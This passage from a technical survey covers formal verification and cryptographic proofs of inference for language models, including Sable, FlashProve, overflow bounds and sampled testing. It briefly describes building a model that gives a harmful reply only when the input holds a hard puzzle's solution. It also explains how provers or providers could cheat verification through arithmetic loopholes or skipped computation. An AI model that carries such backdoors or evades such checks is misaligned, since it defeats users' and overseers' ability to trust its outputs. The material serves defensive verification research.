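The hardness class is arguably the real obstacle. Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. Someone could also create a hard case deliberately. Because a network can encode a logic puzzle, they could build a model that gives a harmful response only when the input contains the solution to a very hard puzzle. Verifying that the response never occurs would then be as hard as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

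The complexity class can't explain why verifiers handle digit classifiers but not language models, since both problems are in NP. Hardness proofs also rely on specially constructed weights, and networks with trained weights may be much easier to verify. Bit-vector problems are NP-hard in general, yet solvers settled nearly all of those in the 2024 competition. But for Qwen2.5-32B, even a linear-time algorithm would have to process hundreds of billions of multiplications for a 16-token prompt.

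Size doesn't reliably predict difficulty either, since Preiner's multiplication formulas were small but very hard. The combination of size and nested products of unknowns is more likely what stops current verifiers. Because of the hardness class, a method that overcame both would still fail on some models, but not necessarily on the models people use. Bergsträßer and colleagues treat their result as a challenge and suggest looking for kinds of transformers that can't encode large counters.

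### What one bit can change

Complexity classes are too coarse to show the effect of removing a single bit of precision. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) proves that for every p, some one-layer softmax transformer with p bits of fixed-point precision can test whether two strings of 2p − 1 bits are equal, but none can with p − 1 bits of precision.

The theorem covers transformers with a single attention head that adds up one number per position. With p bits, the numerator of the head's weighted average can compare one half of the strings and the denominator the other half. Fewer bits are not enough. For example, when p = 8, the strings have 15 bits, so the first string has 32,768 possible values. It can affect the output only through its contributions to the numerator and denominator. If these have 7 bits each, they have at most 2^14 = 16,384 combinations, so two different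 strings must sometimes have the same effect.

The result also requires a specially arranged input, with padding and some repeated bits, and a guarantee that the first string is not the larger number. No such threshold is known for transformers with several layers. The same counting puts the threshold much higher for wider layers. A layer with 40 heads of 128 values, as in Qwen2.5-32B, has 40 × 129 sums, which could carry 41,280 bits at 8-bit precision and 36,120 at 7-bit precision.

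Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained small one-layer models to compare strings and then quantized them. For 50-bit strings, accuracy averaged 99.5% at 8-bit precision, 88.5% at 6-bit and 74.2% at 4-bit, compared with 50% for guessing. For 30-bit strings, the models averaged only 64.6% at 4-bit precision, although the counting argument does not rule out perfect accuracy there. Much of the loss probably comes from the difficulty of finding good low-precision weights, so the experiment does not test the threshold sharply.

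The theorem still implies that no general rule can transfer proofs from p bits to p − 1 bits. Suppose a verifier proves that an 8-bit model of this kind accepts two strings exactly when they are equal. That property is false for every 7-bit model of the same kind, regardless of the rounding method or the amount of retraining. A particular property, such as robustness on one image, may still hold at the lower precision.

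Adding bits can also break a property, as it did for some images given to the digit classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues. But a proof for a 7-bit model carries over if 8-bit hardware runs the same integers with the same rounding and clipping, because the function has not changed.

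## Generating text token by token, and what to prove about it

The formulas so far describe the scores that a model gives every possible next token after a prompt. To generate a reply, the model repeats this computation, adding each chosen token to the next input. Each token is chosen from about 150,000, either by taking the one with the highest score or by a random draw that favors high scores. Verifying this process requires describing the loop and deciding what to prove about the resulting text.

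The loop can start from any 16-token prompt, and there are 152,064^16, or about 10^83, of them. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that only runs the model and inspects its outputs must try every allowed prompt in the worst case.

### One pass for the whole reply

Researchers often cite the loop as a separate obstacle. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, list "sequential unrolling" among the things existing verifiers can't handle. The concern is justified for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) describes the usual method, which copies the network once per step and feeds each copy's memory into the next. A property that spans five steps then needs a network five times as large.

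Copying a transformer for every generated token would be even worse, because each copy would process the prompt and the reply so far. But nearly all of that work would be repeated. A language model is causal, meaning each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so later tokens can't affect the numbers computed there. If the model is also deterministic, every copy computes the same integers for the positions it shares with the others, so the verifier needs them only once.

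Solberg uses this argument to prove a whole reply in one pass. For a prompt of P tokens and a reply of G tokens, the pass covers P + G − 1 positions, since the model never reads the last token it generates. If the prompt is "a b" and the reply is "c d e", the pass reads four tokens:

| Token read | Token that must have the highest score next |
|---|---|
| a | no requirement |
| b | c |
| c | d |
| d | e |

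A verifier doesn't have the reply in advance, as Solberg's prover does, but the same constraints still work when the reply tokens are unknowns. The constraints determine these tokens in order, so they aren't circular even though the pass reads c and d and also has to produce them. The scores after b depend only on the prompt, so they determine c. The prompt and c then determine d, and so on. Each prompt therefore has exactly one reply that satisfies all the constraints, and it is the reply that step-by-step decoding would give.

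*ProVe* (Jin, Xu et al., 2026) uses the same idea to speed up generation. The model proposes a block of tokens, and a second pass checks the whole block at once. The system keeps the tokens before the first mismatch and corrects the mismatched token. The output is the same as with ordinary greedy decoding, and a 32-billion-parameter model generated it 2.5 times as fast on average.

The saving for a verifier is large. The table applies the earlier counts for Qwen2.5-32B to a 16-token prompt:

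| Formula | Positions | Products of two unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reply token | 16 | 144 million |
| 100 reply tokens, one pass | 115 | 4.8 billion |
| 100 reply tokens, one copy of the model per token | 6,550 | 192 billion |

How much decoding enlarges the formula therefore depends on the length of the prompt as well as the reply. Here the number of products grows 33-fold, mostly because attention compares every pair of positions. With a 1,000-token prompt, the same reply would increase that number by only about 21%.

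The argument fails if the model is not deterministic, for example when a different batch size changes a token in floating-point inference. It also fails if later tokens can affect earlier positions through a shared scale, as they can in Karim's program tritify. Solberg sets a separate scale for each position, which keeps the function causal.

### What the reply still adds

For each generated token, the formula must require that no other token scores higher, which takes 152,063 comparisons. The chosen token is unknown, so it needs as many 0/1 variables as a free prompt token. The same variables select the next position's input vector.

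Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the reply, so these variables add no new cases in principle. In practice, the solver has to work out which token comes next. If its bounds on the scores are too loose to rule out most of the vocabulary, it must allow for almost any vector at the next position. The bounds there are then about as wide as for a free prompt token, and the same can happen at every later step. These loose bounds are probably a more serious problem than the size of the formula.

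**Ties** need an exact rule. Solberg's scores are integers in units of 1/256, and the token with the smallest index wins a tie. If the scores are 7, 9 and 9, the second token wins. The formula therefore requires the chosen token's score to be strictly higher than every earlier token's score and at least as high as every later token's.

**Sampling** needs a rule for the random draw. At temperature 1, Solberg gives each token the weight 4,096·exp(−g), rounded to an integer, where g is the gap between its score and the highest one. Gaps of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of 4,096, 1,507 and 554, for a total of 6,157. A hash function then computes a 30-bit number u from a seed, and the draw picks the point floor(u·6,157/2^30). If u is 80% of 2^30, the point is 4,925. The first token covers points 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 5,602, so the draw selects the second token.

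A verifier can treat u as a free unknown at each step instead of encoding the hash function. The proof then covers every possible seed, but the solver may report a sequence of draws that no seed produces.

Because the token weights are rounded, a claim that something never happens can be true even under sampling. A real-valued softmax gives every token a nonzero probability at every step, so no string is strictly impossible. In Solberg's version, a token gets a weight of zero if its probability is below about 1/8,192 of the top token's.

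**Stopping** depends on the output, because a reply ends at a stop token or at a maximum length. One formula for the maximum length also covers shorter replies, because in a causal model the tokens after the stop token can't affect those before it, and the property can ignore them. But the formula has to encode every generation step of the longest allowed reply.

### Four candidate properties

Even a perfect solver would need a property to prove. The candidate properties below differ mainly in how much of their definition a person has to supply.

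| Property | Is it a formula? | Who supplies the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps don't change the answer | yes, with a list of swaps and a test for "same answer" | a dictionary or editor, and the application's designer |
| A given string is never produced | yes | whoever wants to keep the string out |
| The quantized model gives the same tokens as the original | yes, if the original's arithmetic is fixed | nobody, since the original is the specification |
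| No answer is harmful | only with a program that judges answers | whoever writes or trains that program |

### Changes of wording

The transformer verifiers described earlier let a word's vector vary within a radius that may not include even one synonym. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, find the same problem with sentence vectors, since almost none of the vectors in such a region correspond to any sentence. They call this mismatch the embedding gap. Larger regions contain more real rephrasings but are harder to verify.

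Casadio and colleagues instead compute the vectors of a sentence and several rephrasings and enclose them in a box. These boxes were easier to verify than the usual regions and contained more unseen rephrasings. But a box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. In one example, a chatbot must recognize when a user asks whether it is human, and a language model rephrased such a question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If a box contains both questions, a proof for that box guarantees that the chatbot will misread the second as asking whether it is human.

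Limiting the input to a list of allowed word swaps avoids the gap. If each of ten words can be kept or replaced with one of two synonyms, there are 3^10 = 59,049 versions of the sentence. As long as each word and synonym is a single token, the formula needs only 30 binary variables for the input, compared with 1.5 million for ten free tokens.

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2024) verifies a property of this kind for a causal transformer. Its method, ARC-Tran, also allows edits that change the length of the text. For example, deleting "to" from "to the movie" moves "the" into first place, so ARC-Tran combines the vector for each word with the vector for its new position.

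The other difficulty is that attention looks back at all earlier words, which makes it expensive to track every combination of edits. ARC-Tran rewrites attention as a running average. Suppose the exponentials of three scores are 1, 3 and 4, and the values are 10, 20 and 40:

- After the first position, the average is 10 and the total weight is 1.
- The second position has 3/4 of the new total, so the average becomes 3/4 × 20 + 1/4 × 10 = 17.5.
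- The third has 4/8, so the average becomes 1/2 × 40 + 1/2 × 17.5 = 28.75.

This equals the ordinary weighted average, (10 + 60 + 160)/8. Each step uses only the previous average and total, so the verifier can bound those two numbers instead of storing every earlier position.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni tested ARC-Tran on a classifier that labels movie reviews as positive or negative. The classifier has one attention layer with two heads and no layer normalization. They tried to prove that the label stays correct for every version of a sentence with up to two duplicated words and two synonym swaps. When they also used ARC-Tran's bounds in training, ARC-Tran proved this for 64.80% of the test sentences, and checking every version showed that it was true for 72.71%. With ordinary training, it was true for 63.32%, but ARC-Tran could prove it for only 9.06%.

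These proofs apply to real-valued arithmetic. An integer version of the running average would round at every step, so its result could differ from that of an integer softmax that divides once at the end. The classifier also doesn't generate text. For a chatbot, someone would have to define when two differently worded replies count as the same answer.

### Strings that should never appear

A ban on a particular string is easy to write as a formula. Wadhwa and colleagues, for example, check whether a model's reply contains any of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection. The formula has to cover every way of splitting the string into tokens, since different token sequences can spell the same text.

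However, the property is often false if the prompt can be anything, because a user can ask a model to repeat a string. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens and found that, for over 97% of them, adding a prompt of at most ten tokens could make the model output the passage's actual next token. The model would probably have ranked many of those tokens highly without the added prompt, so the result is weaker evidence about unusual tokens.

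For some tokens, the final layer alone is enough to prove that the model can never give them the highest score. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, use linear programming to check whether any vector entering that layer could give a token the highest score. If a token's weights are the average of three other tokens' weights, for instance, its score is the average of their scores and can never exceed the largest. They found such unreachable tokens, mostly rare or garbled, in 13 of 143 translation models and in none of 7 language models. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a narrow final layer does not by itself make any token unreachable, so whether a token is unreachable depends on the particular weights.

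Rounding can invalidate such a proof. Suppose the other three scores are 10.4, 10.0 and 8.7, so the unreachable token scores their average, 9.7. After rounding to integers, its score ties with the highest at 10, and the token is chosen if it has the smallest index among those tied. A bit-precise check would have to include the rounding and the tie rule.

Simple counting shows that most long strings are unreachable. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one reply, so 16-token prompts can produce at most one in 152,064 of all 17-token strings. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit even for prompts made of arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. The reachable share of strings shrinks exponentially beyond a length proportional to the prompt's. But counting can't establish whether a particular password or address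 is unreachable.

### Agreement with a reference model

To compare a quantized model with its original, a verifier can write formulas for both, give them the same prompt and search for a difference in the tokens they choose. If the original runs in floating point, the verifier must first specify the order in which it adds numbers.

The main problem is that the property is false. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, for example, differs from the original on about one token in seven. A weaker property might hold, such as agreement whenever the original's top token leads by a certain margin. But someone would have to choose the margin, and if it were large enough to make the property true, the property might apply to too few cases to be useful.

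Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing language models with weighted automata, which are finite-state machines where each token causes transitions with fixed weights. Algorithms for analyzing these automata already exist. The method starts from the same running average as ARC-Tran, for one layer of real-valued attention. (The published construction divides by the total weight again at the end, although the running average already includes that division.) It then evaluates the model on every combination of a short beginning and a short ending, arranges the results in a matrix and compresses the matrix into an automaton.

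They prove that the automaton is exact up to the chosen length if the matrix has low enough rank, and that otherwise its error is limited by how much the compression discards. But the matrix grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, a matrix covering beginnings and endings of up to two tokens would have about 5 × 10^20 entries. They did not run the method on a real transformer.

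Their second result is a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton. Passing it would not prove that the model never produces a given string, because two distributions can be within 0.01 of each other, by the test's measure, and still differ by almost half a percentage point in the probability of one forbidden string.

### Harmful answers and narrower rules

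Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Anyone who evaluates it has to choose a program to judge replies, and any guarantee depends on how accurate that program is. For toxicity, they use a classifier that flags any reply that scores at least 0.5. To prove that a model never gives a flagged reply, a verifier would need a formula for the classifier as well as for the model. Harmful replies that the classifier misses would not count as violations.

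The property almost certainly doesn't hold for all prompts, because a model that can repeat a user's sentence can repeat a toxic one. The precondition would have to exclude prompts that ask for such repetition without excluding the ones that matter, and defining it is about as hard as defining harm.

Narrow applications can have much clearer rules. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, examine a four-layer model that generates manufacturing plans for machine parts from a vocabulary of 53 tokens. By convention, each plan has exactly one shaping operation, then any number of refining operations, then any number of finishing operations. This rule is easy to write as a formula over tokens, and it comes from manufacturing practice rather than from the model's developers.

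A second model writes molecules as text, and a standard chemistry program decides whether each molecule is valid. For 181 of 200 prompts, the model could produce at least one complete but invalid molecule. The method can prove that the model can produce invalid molecules for a prompt, but it can't prove that the model never will, because it skips tokens with a probability below 0.5%.

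## Proofs that a single run was computed correctly

A provider can prove that it computed one reply correctly, although nobody can yet prove a property of a large language model for every prompt. A proof of inference is a file showing that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular prompt. A person can check it without the model's weights or a graphics processor.

### What the proof establishes

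The main motive for such proofs, according to Anthropic, is that a user can't tell whether a reply came from the advertised model. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper one, or an attacker might have altered the text in transit. The proofs could also help inspectors check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

In Sable, Solberg's proof system for integer models, each proof refers to five things:

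- a commitment to the weights, which is a short fingerprint published in advance
- the decoding rules: the temperature, the maximum length and the stop tokens
- the prompt
- the reply
- a random number from the client, which helps determine the seed for sampling

The proof shows that the integer function, run on this prompt with these weights, rules and seed, gives exactly this reply. The stopping rule has to be part of the claim. Without it, a server could shorten "It is safe unless heated" to "It is safe", and the shorter reply would still pass verification.

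A proof can be valid even if the model's answer is false or harmful, and it covers only one prompt. The client must also see every input token, including any instructions the provider added, because a hidden instruction would change the prompt.

### Committing to the numbers

The prover first fixes the weights so that it can't change them later. Sable does this with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at twice as many points. For example, the weights 3 and 5 become the line 3 + 5x, with the values 3, 8, 13 and 18 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 3, 9, 15 and 21, so three of the four values change. Because any change to the weights alters at least half of the values, a checker can detect it from a small random sample.

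The prover then hashes the values in a tree. Hashing turns data into a short string that changes unpredictably with the data, and the strings at the top of the tree fix everything below them. The prover can later reveal any value along with the hashes that connect it to the top.

Next, the prover runs the model and commits to a record of the run in the same way. The record would fill several terabytes for 16,384 tokens, so Sable never stores it whole. It keeps the vectors that pass between blocks and recomputes the rest one block at a time.

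The prover learns the random numbers for the checks only after committing to its record. It computes them by hashing everything committed so far, so it can't choose its record to suit them.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of the work in a run is matrix multiplication. Let A hold activations and B hold weights, and let C be their claimed product:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
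| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

Instead of checking each entry of C, the checker combines them with random weights. For a random number r, it takes (1 − r) times the first row plus r times the second, and it combines the columns in the same way with another random number s. With r = 2 and s = 3:

- The rows of A combine to (5, 6).
- The columns of B combine to (8, 10).
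- The entries of C combine to 100, which equals 5·8 + 6·10.

If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, C would have given 106 instead.

The sumcheck protocol lets the checker confirm the 100 without reading the matrices. The prover sends the polynomial

g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t²,

which equals the first product, 40, at t = 0 and the second, 60, at t = 1. The checker confirms that these add up to 100 and picks a random t, say 4. Since g(4) = 144, the prover now has to justify only two numbers, 5 + 4 = 9 for A and 8 + 2·4 = 16 for B. The checker compares the 16 with the commitment to the weights. The 9 becomes a claim about the output of whichever step produced A.

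A prover that claimed 106 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different quadratics agree at most at two points, and Sable draws t from about 2^124 possibilities, so she would almost certainly detect the lie. Longer sums need more rounds, but each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products needs only 12 rounds.

The checks run backward through the model, from the reply to the prompt. For 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B performs about 130 trillion multiplications by weights, while the checker performs about 11 million multiplications and 4.2 million hash computations.

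### Checking tables and rounding

Softmax and the other non-linear steps read their results from tables, so the prover must show that every result is in the table. Sable uses a lookup argument called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the run reads 2, 2 and 3. For any number Z outside the table,

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3).

The left side has one term per look-up, and the right side has one term per table entry used, multiplied by the number of times the run read that entry. If the run had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), which no set of counts for 1, 2 and 3 can match for every Z. The prover must commit to the counts before it learns Z.

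When a table contains inputs and outputs, the proof uses a random number to combine each pair into one value. Table lookups can also check rounding. For the example neuron, y = floor(s/4) exactly when the remainder s − 4y is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the prover looks up the remainder in a table of those four numbers.

### Keeping the arithmetic honest

For speed, Sable computes with remainders after division by the prime p = 2,130,706,433. This creates a loophole, because two different integers can have the same remainder.

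For example, suppose p = 101 and the neuron's sum s is 3. The correct output is 0, with remainder 3. But a dishonest prover could claim 26 with remainder 0, because 3 − 4·26 = −101, which equals 0 modulo 101. Another look-up prevents this by confirming that the output y lies between −8 and 11, the range that interval analysis gave for this neuron, where only the correct output passes.

Sable adds such bounds to every step, and Solberg proves that, with these bounds, equality modulo p implies equality over the integers. The bounds are easy to get wrong. In one normalization step, shifting the number 130,050 left by 14 bits gives p + 32,767, which equals 32,767 modulo p. That is a valid table input, so without a bound the prover could have used a completely wrong scale. Another missing bound would have let a forger change every token that a small test model generated.

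The look-up check can also miss an invalid value. If the same invalid value a appeared p times in the run, its terms would add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p. A run of 16,384 tokens involves more than 300p look-ups, so Sable divides them into batches of at most 2^30 and counts each batch separately.

With these bounds, Solberg estimates that a false claim has about a 2^−103 chance of passing per attempt. The estimate relies on standard assumptions about hash functions, and one step of the argument combines known theorems in a way that no published theorem covers exactly. A proof of inference is therefore a slightly weaker kind of proof than a solver's, which doesn't depend on chance, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

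### What Sable's proofs cost

Sable runs on a single graphics processor with 96 GB of memory. The overhead in the table compares proving time with the time Solberg's own integer program takes to run the model.

| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Overhead | Proof size | Checking time, one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50× | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 41× | 346 MiB | 40 s |
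| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 53× | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| | 16,384 | 668.7 s | 50× | 477 MiB | 56 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 17× | 106 MiB | 20 s |
| | 16,384 | 265.7 s | 21× | 220 MiB | 30 s |

The overhead for Qwen2.5-32B at 4,096 tokens is about 90× compared with an ordinary 8-bit floating-point server. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B are low mostly because the integer program generates text slowly with that model. At rental prices, a proof for Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384.

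All the runs used a long prompt and generated only 16 tokens. This split probably makes little difference, since the time taken depends almost entirely on the total length. The content doesn't matter either, as a prompt of ordinary text took as long as one of random tokens.

Sable's main limitation is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they reveal more than the truth of the claim. Each proof reveals 153 random samples of the encoded weights, and half of the encoded values are enough to reconstruct the original weights, just as two points are enough to determine a line. After about 19,000 proofs, a client could recover the entire model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

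However, anyone with a suitable graphics processor can rerun the integer function for those models. Rerunning the 4,096-token example takes 1.86 seconds, a tenth of the time needed to check the proof. For now, Sable's proofs mainly help people who lack such a processor or don't want to store the weights.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produces zero-knowledge proofs but approximates the non-linear functions. According to Solberg, it took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token on Qwen2.5-32B, partly because it runs on newer hardware and doesn't hide the weights.

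*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkLLM more narrowly, as covering only components such as softmax. Its own system proves complete replies in zero knowledge, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Splitting the work among several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

Sable may not be the only system to reach this size. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable has presented a prover for Gemma 4 31B with up to 16,000 tokens. But Attestable has not named its proof system or published a security analysis, so outsiders can't assess the claim.

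Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles the much larger Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Its proofs are zero-knowledge, so a provider could use them without publishing the weights. Solberg reports that each proof is about 18.8 MB and that one H100 processor proves 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

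A FlashProve proof covers less of the reply, however. By default it checks a single token, the one with the highest score given the preceding text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser rule than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the server cut short. On the other hand, its developers proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, which Solberg has not done for Sable.

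### Proving that floating-point errors stay small

Both Sable and FlashProve require the provider to run an integer model. Song objects that if a provider's floating-point model chooses a different token from the integer model, even an honest provider can't produce a proof, and each failure leaks a little information about the hidden computation.

Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, leaves the floating-point model unchanged. While the model runs, the system records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. Afterward, it selects some blocks at random, recomputes them from their recorded inputs and checks that the recorded outputs are close enough. A published rounding contract sets the allowed error for each operation.

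In the earlier BF16 example, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 came to 1 or about 1.0078, depending on the order of addition. The exact sum is 1.0043, so a contract that allows an error of 0.005 accepts both. Because each check starts from the recorded inputs, the allowed errors don't build up from one block to the next. In tests on five models, the contracts accepted all of the nearly four million honestly computed blocks and rows.

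Sampling, however, gives a much weaker guarantee. By default, a provider can falsify just under half of the computation, or just under half of the tokens in every reply, and still pass. If half of the blocks are wrong, 105 random samples miss all of them with probability 2^−105. Song allows for a cheater that tries 2^64 times, which leaves a chance of about 2^−41 that at least one attempt passes. Lowering the threshold from half to 10% requires 691 samples instead of 105 in each of three categories, which makes proving take 6.6 times as much work.

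Song chose the default to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which makes nearly every block wrong. Some unusual tricks can still escape detection. In an 80-layer model, for example, a provider could set the prompt's internal values to zero after the sixth layer and skip 92% of the work on the prompt. Song estimates that only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. Nobody has measured how this would affect the replies.

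| System | Model that runs | What a proof covers | Weights stay hidden | Largest model with a complete proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | integer | the whole reply, including sampling and stopping | no | Qwen3-32B |
| FlashProve | integer | one token by default | yes | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
| FlashProve-Next | floating-point | random samples of the run | intended, but the security proof is incomplete | Qwen3-0.6B |

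If a future verifier proved that an integer model never produces a certain string, a Sable proof could extend that guarantee to a given reply by showing that the reply came from that exact model. FlashProve-Next can't do this because its contract permits many different outputs, and a single altered token, which may be enough to produce the forbidden string, would usually go unnoticed.

### Why following one run is so much easier

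The equations that Sable checks are close to those a verifier of all inputs would need. The difference is that the prover already has every number.

Proving a single run removes the main difficulty with attention, because the sumcheck protocol handles the product of two known activations the same way as the product of an activation and a weight. Each attention score then needs one table look-up and one stored result, however much it could vary on other prompts. Attention still makes long texts slower to prove, but the increase is modest and predictable. One sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 1.57 times as long to prove as four sequences of 4,096.

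A proof of inference for one bad prompt can show that a property is false, even to someone who has never seen the weights. But no single run can show that a property holds for all inputs, and most complexity theorists believe that for problems of this kind, some true statements have no short proof.

Faster provers therefore don't help much with universal proofs. A 50-fold speedup makes it practical to prove much longer runs or larger models, but it would not let us try every prompt that is even one token longer, because each free token multiplies the number of prompts by 152,064.

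## Guarantees for limited inputs, parts of a model and redesigned models

Proving a property for every prompt is feasible when the property is simple enough to settle without a search. Other guarantees are possible when the proof covers fewer prompts, only part of a model, or a model redesigned to make verification easier.

| Guarantee | Inputs | Arithmetic | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums never overflow | every prompt | deployed integers | 32 billion parameters |
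| Replies obey a rule | a finite list of prompts | deployed integers | 32 billion parameters |
| Failures are rare | random prompts from one source | any | any model |
| Part of a model follows a simple rule | 1,280 prompts | exact fractions | three connections in a model the size of GPT-2 |
| A counting program has a stated property | texts of any length | unlimited integers | small programs |
| A quantized classifier gives the original's answer | every input | low-bit numbers, real-valued sums | small digit classifiers |

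### Sums that cannot overflow

A sum overflows when it exceeds the largest number its accumulator can hold, and the result usually wraps around to the other end of the range. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 100 + 50 gives −106. For an integer language model, a short calculation can rule out overflow for every prompt.

In Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the activations and weights that enter a matrix product lie between −127 and 127, and no sum has more than 2^15 products, so every sum has a magnitude of at most 2^15 · 127² = 528,515,072. This is below 2^29, and a 32-bit accumulator can hold numbers up to almost 2^31, so the sums cannot overflow. The bound depends only on these two limits, so it holds for any prompt, weights and order of addition.

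Attention requires more care because its sums grow with the length of the text. An attention weight can be as large as 1,024 before the final division, and a value as large as 127, so a sum over a million positions could exceed 100 billion. Solberg adds up 4,096 positions at a time, which keeps each partial sum below 2^29, and rounds the partial sums before combining them. This works for texts of up to 2^20 (about a million) tokens.

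Some chips save energy with narrower accumulators, where the widths alone don't guarantee safety. *A2Q* (2023), by Colbert and colleagues, makes the guarantee part of training. If the inputs have N bits with a sign, none is larger in size than 2^(N−1), and a P-bit accumulator can hold numbers up to 2^(P−1) − 1. A weighted sum therefore can't overflow as long as

Σ|w_i| ≤ (2^(P−1) − 1)/2^(N−1).

With 8-bit inputs and a 16-bit accumulator, the absolute values of the integer weights in one sum may total at most 255. For a sum of 27,648 products, nearly all the weights would have to be zero. A 24-bit accumulator raises the limit to 65,535, an average of 2.4 per weight for that sum. Training under such a limit pushes many weights to zero, which would make a verifier's formula smaller.

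The limit on the weights does not require knowing which inputs the network will receive. The alternative is to run sample inputs and see how often sums overflow. *A2Q+* (2024), a follow-up, objects that such estimates do require knowing the inputs, and that relying on them can create security holes.

A safe accumulator doesn't prevent wrapping in the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) makes this point about A2Q and studies how a wrapped activation, which may have the wrong sign, corrupts later layers. Solberg avoids wrapping in the vector that runs through the blocks by clipping it to 24 bits after each addition. An extreme prompt could make the result inaccurate, but it would still be defined.

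The function is undefined for some conceivable inputs because clipping doesn't cover every step. For Qwen2.5-32B, the remaining risks are a gate value outside the SiLU table, a shift by more bits than the function allows, and a left shift whose result doesn't fit in 24 bits.

Solberg also changed the model slightly so that no prompt can make the shift applied to queries, keys and values too large. This shift depends on the sum of squares of a row. Since a row has 5,120 entries of at most 127, the conversion program can calculate the largest shift that any prompt could cause. Where that shift would be too large, the program uses a coarser scale for the weights. This affected only 134 of 458,752 columns.

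A similar argument might bound the gate values. Normalization gives each row a length of about 127, after correcting for scale. A gate value therefore can't exceed about 127 times the length of its weight vector, plus an allowance for rounding. A program could check this limit for all 1.8 million gates in one pass, using only the weights. If the limit were too loose for some gates, a designer could clip their values instead.

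### Lists and random samples of prompts

Running a deterministic model on every prompt in a finite list proves whether it meets a requirement on that list. Solberg's integer function gives exactly one output for each combination of prompt, seed and decoding rules, so a reply that meets the requirement once will meet it every time those inputs are repeated. The proof assumes that the program and the hardware compute the function correctly, which proofs of inference can confirm for individual runs.

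With an ordinary floating-point model, the tester would also have to fix the batch size and the type of processor, or go through the list again for each combination of the two.

The cost is easy to estimate. On one graphics processor, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B took about 77 seconds to read 32 prompts of 4,096 tokens and write 512 tokens in reply to each. At that speed:

| List | Prompts | Time on one processor |
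|---|---|---|
| A test set | 10,000 | 7 hours |
| A template with 500 drug names and 100 ages | 50,000 | 33 hours |
| One free token in a fixed prompt | 152,064 | 4 days |
| Two free tokens in a fixed prompt | 23 billion | about 1,800 years |

Checking only the first token of each reply, or reusing the computation for the shared part of the prompts, would make the method much faster. But neither would make it practical to check prompts with a third or fourth free token. The method therefore suits applications where software builds the prompt from menus or database entries. If users can type freely, a single misspelling produces a prompt that isn't on the checked list.

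**Random samples** support a weaker claim about a much larger set. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts independently from some source and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. This bound is inversely proportional to the sample size, so a bound of one in a million would take about 3 million prompts with no failures.

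This calculation does not depend on the model's size or arithmetic, so it works for floating-point models too, provided the tests also sample the conditions on the server. But the result has two serious limitations.

First, a low failure rate can still mean many failures. At a rate of 0.03%, a service with 10 million requests a day could have up to 3,000 daily failures. The same rate would allow about 10^79 failures among all 16-token prompts.

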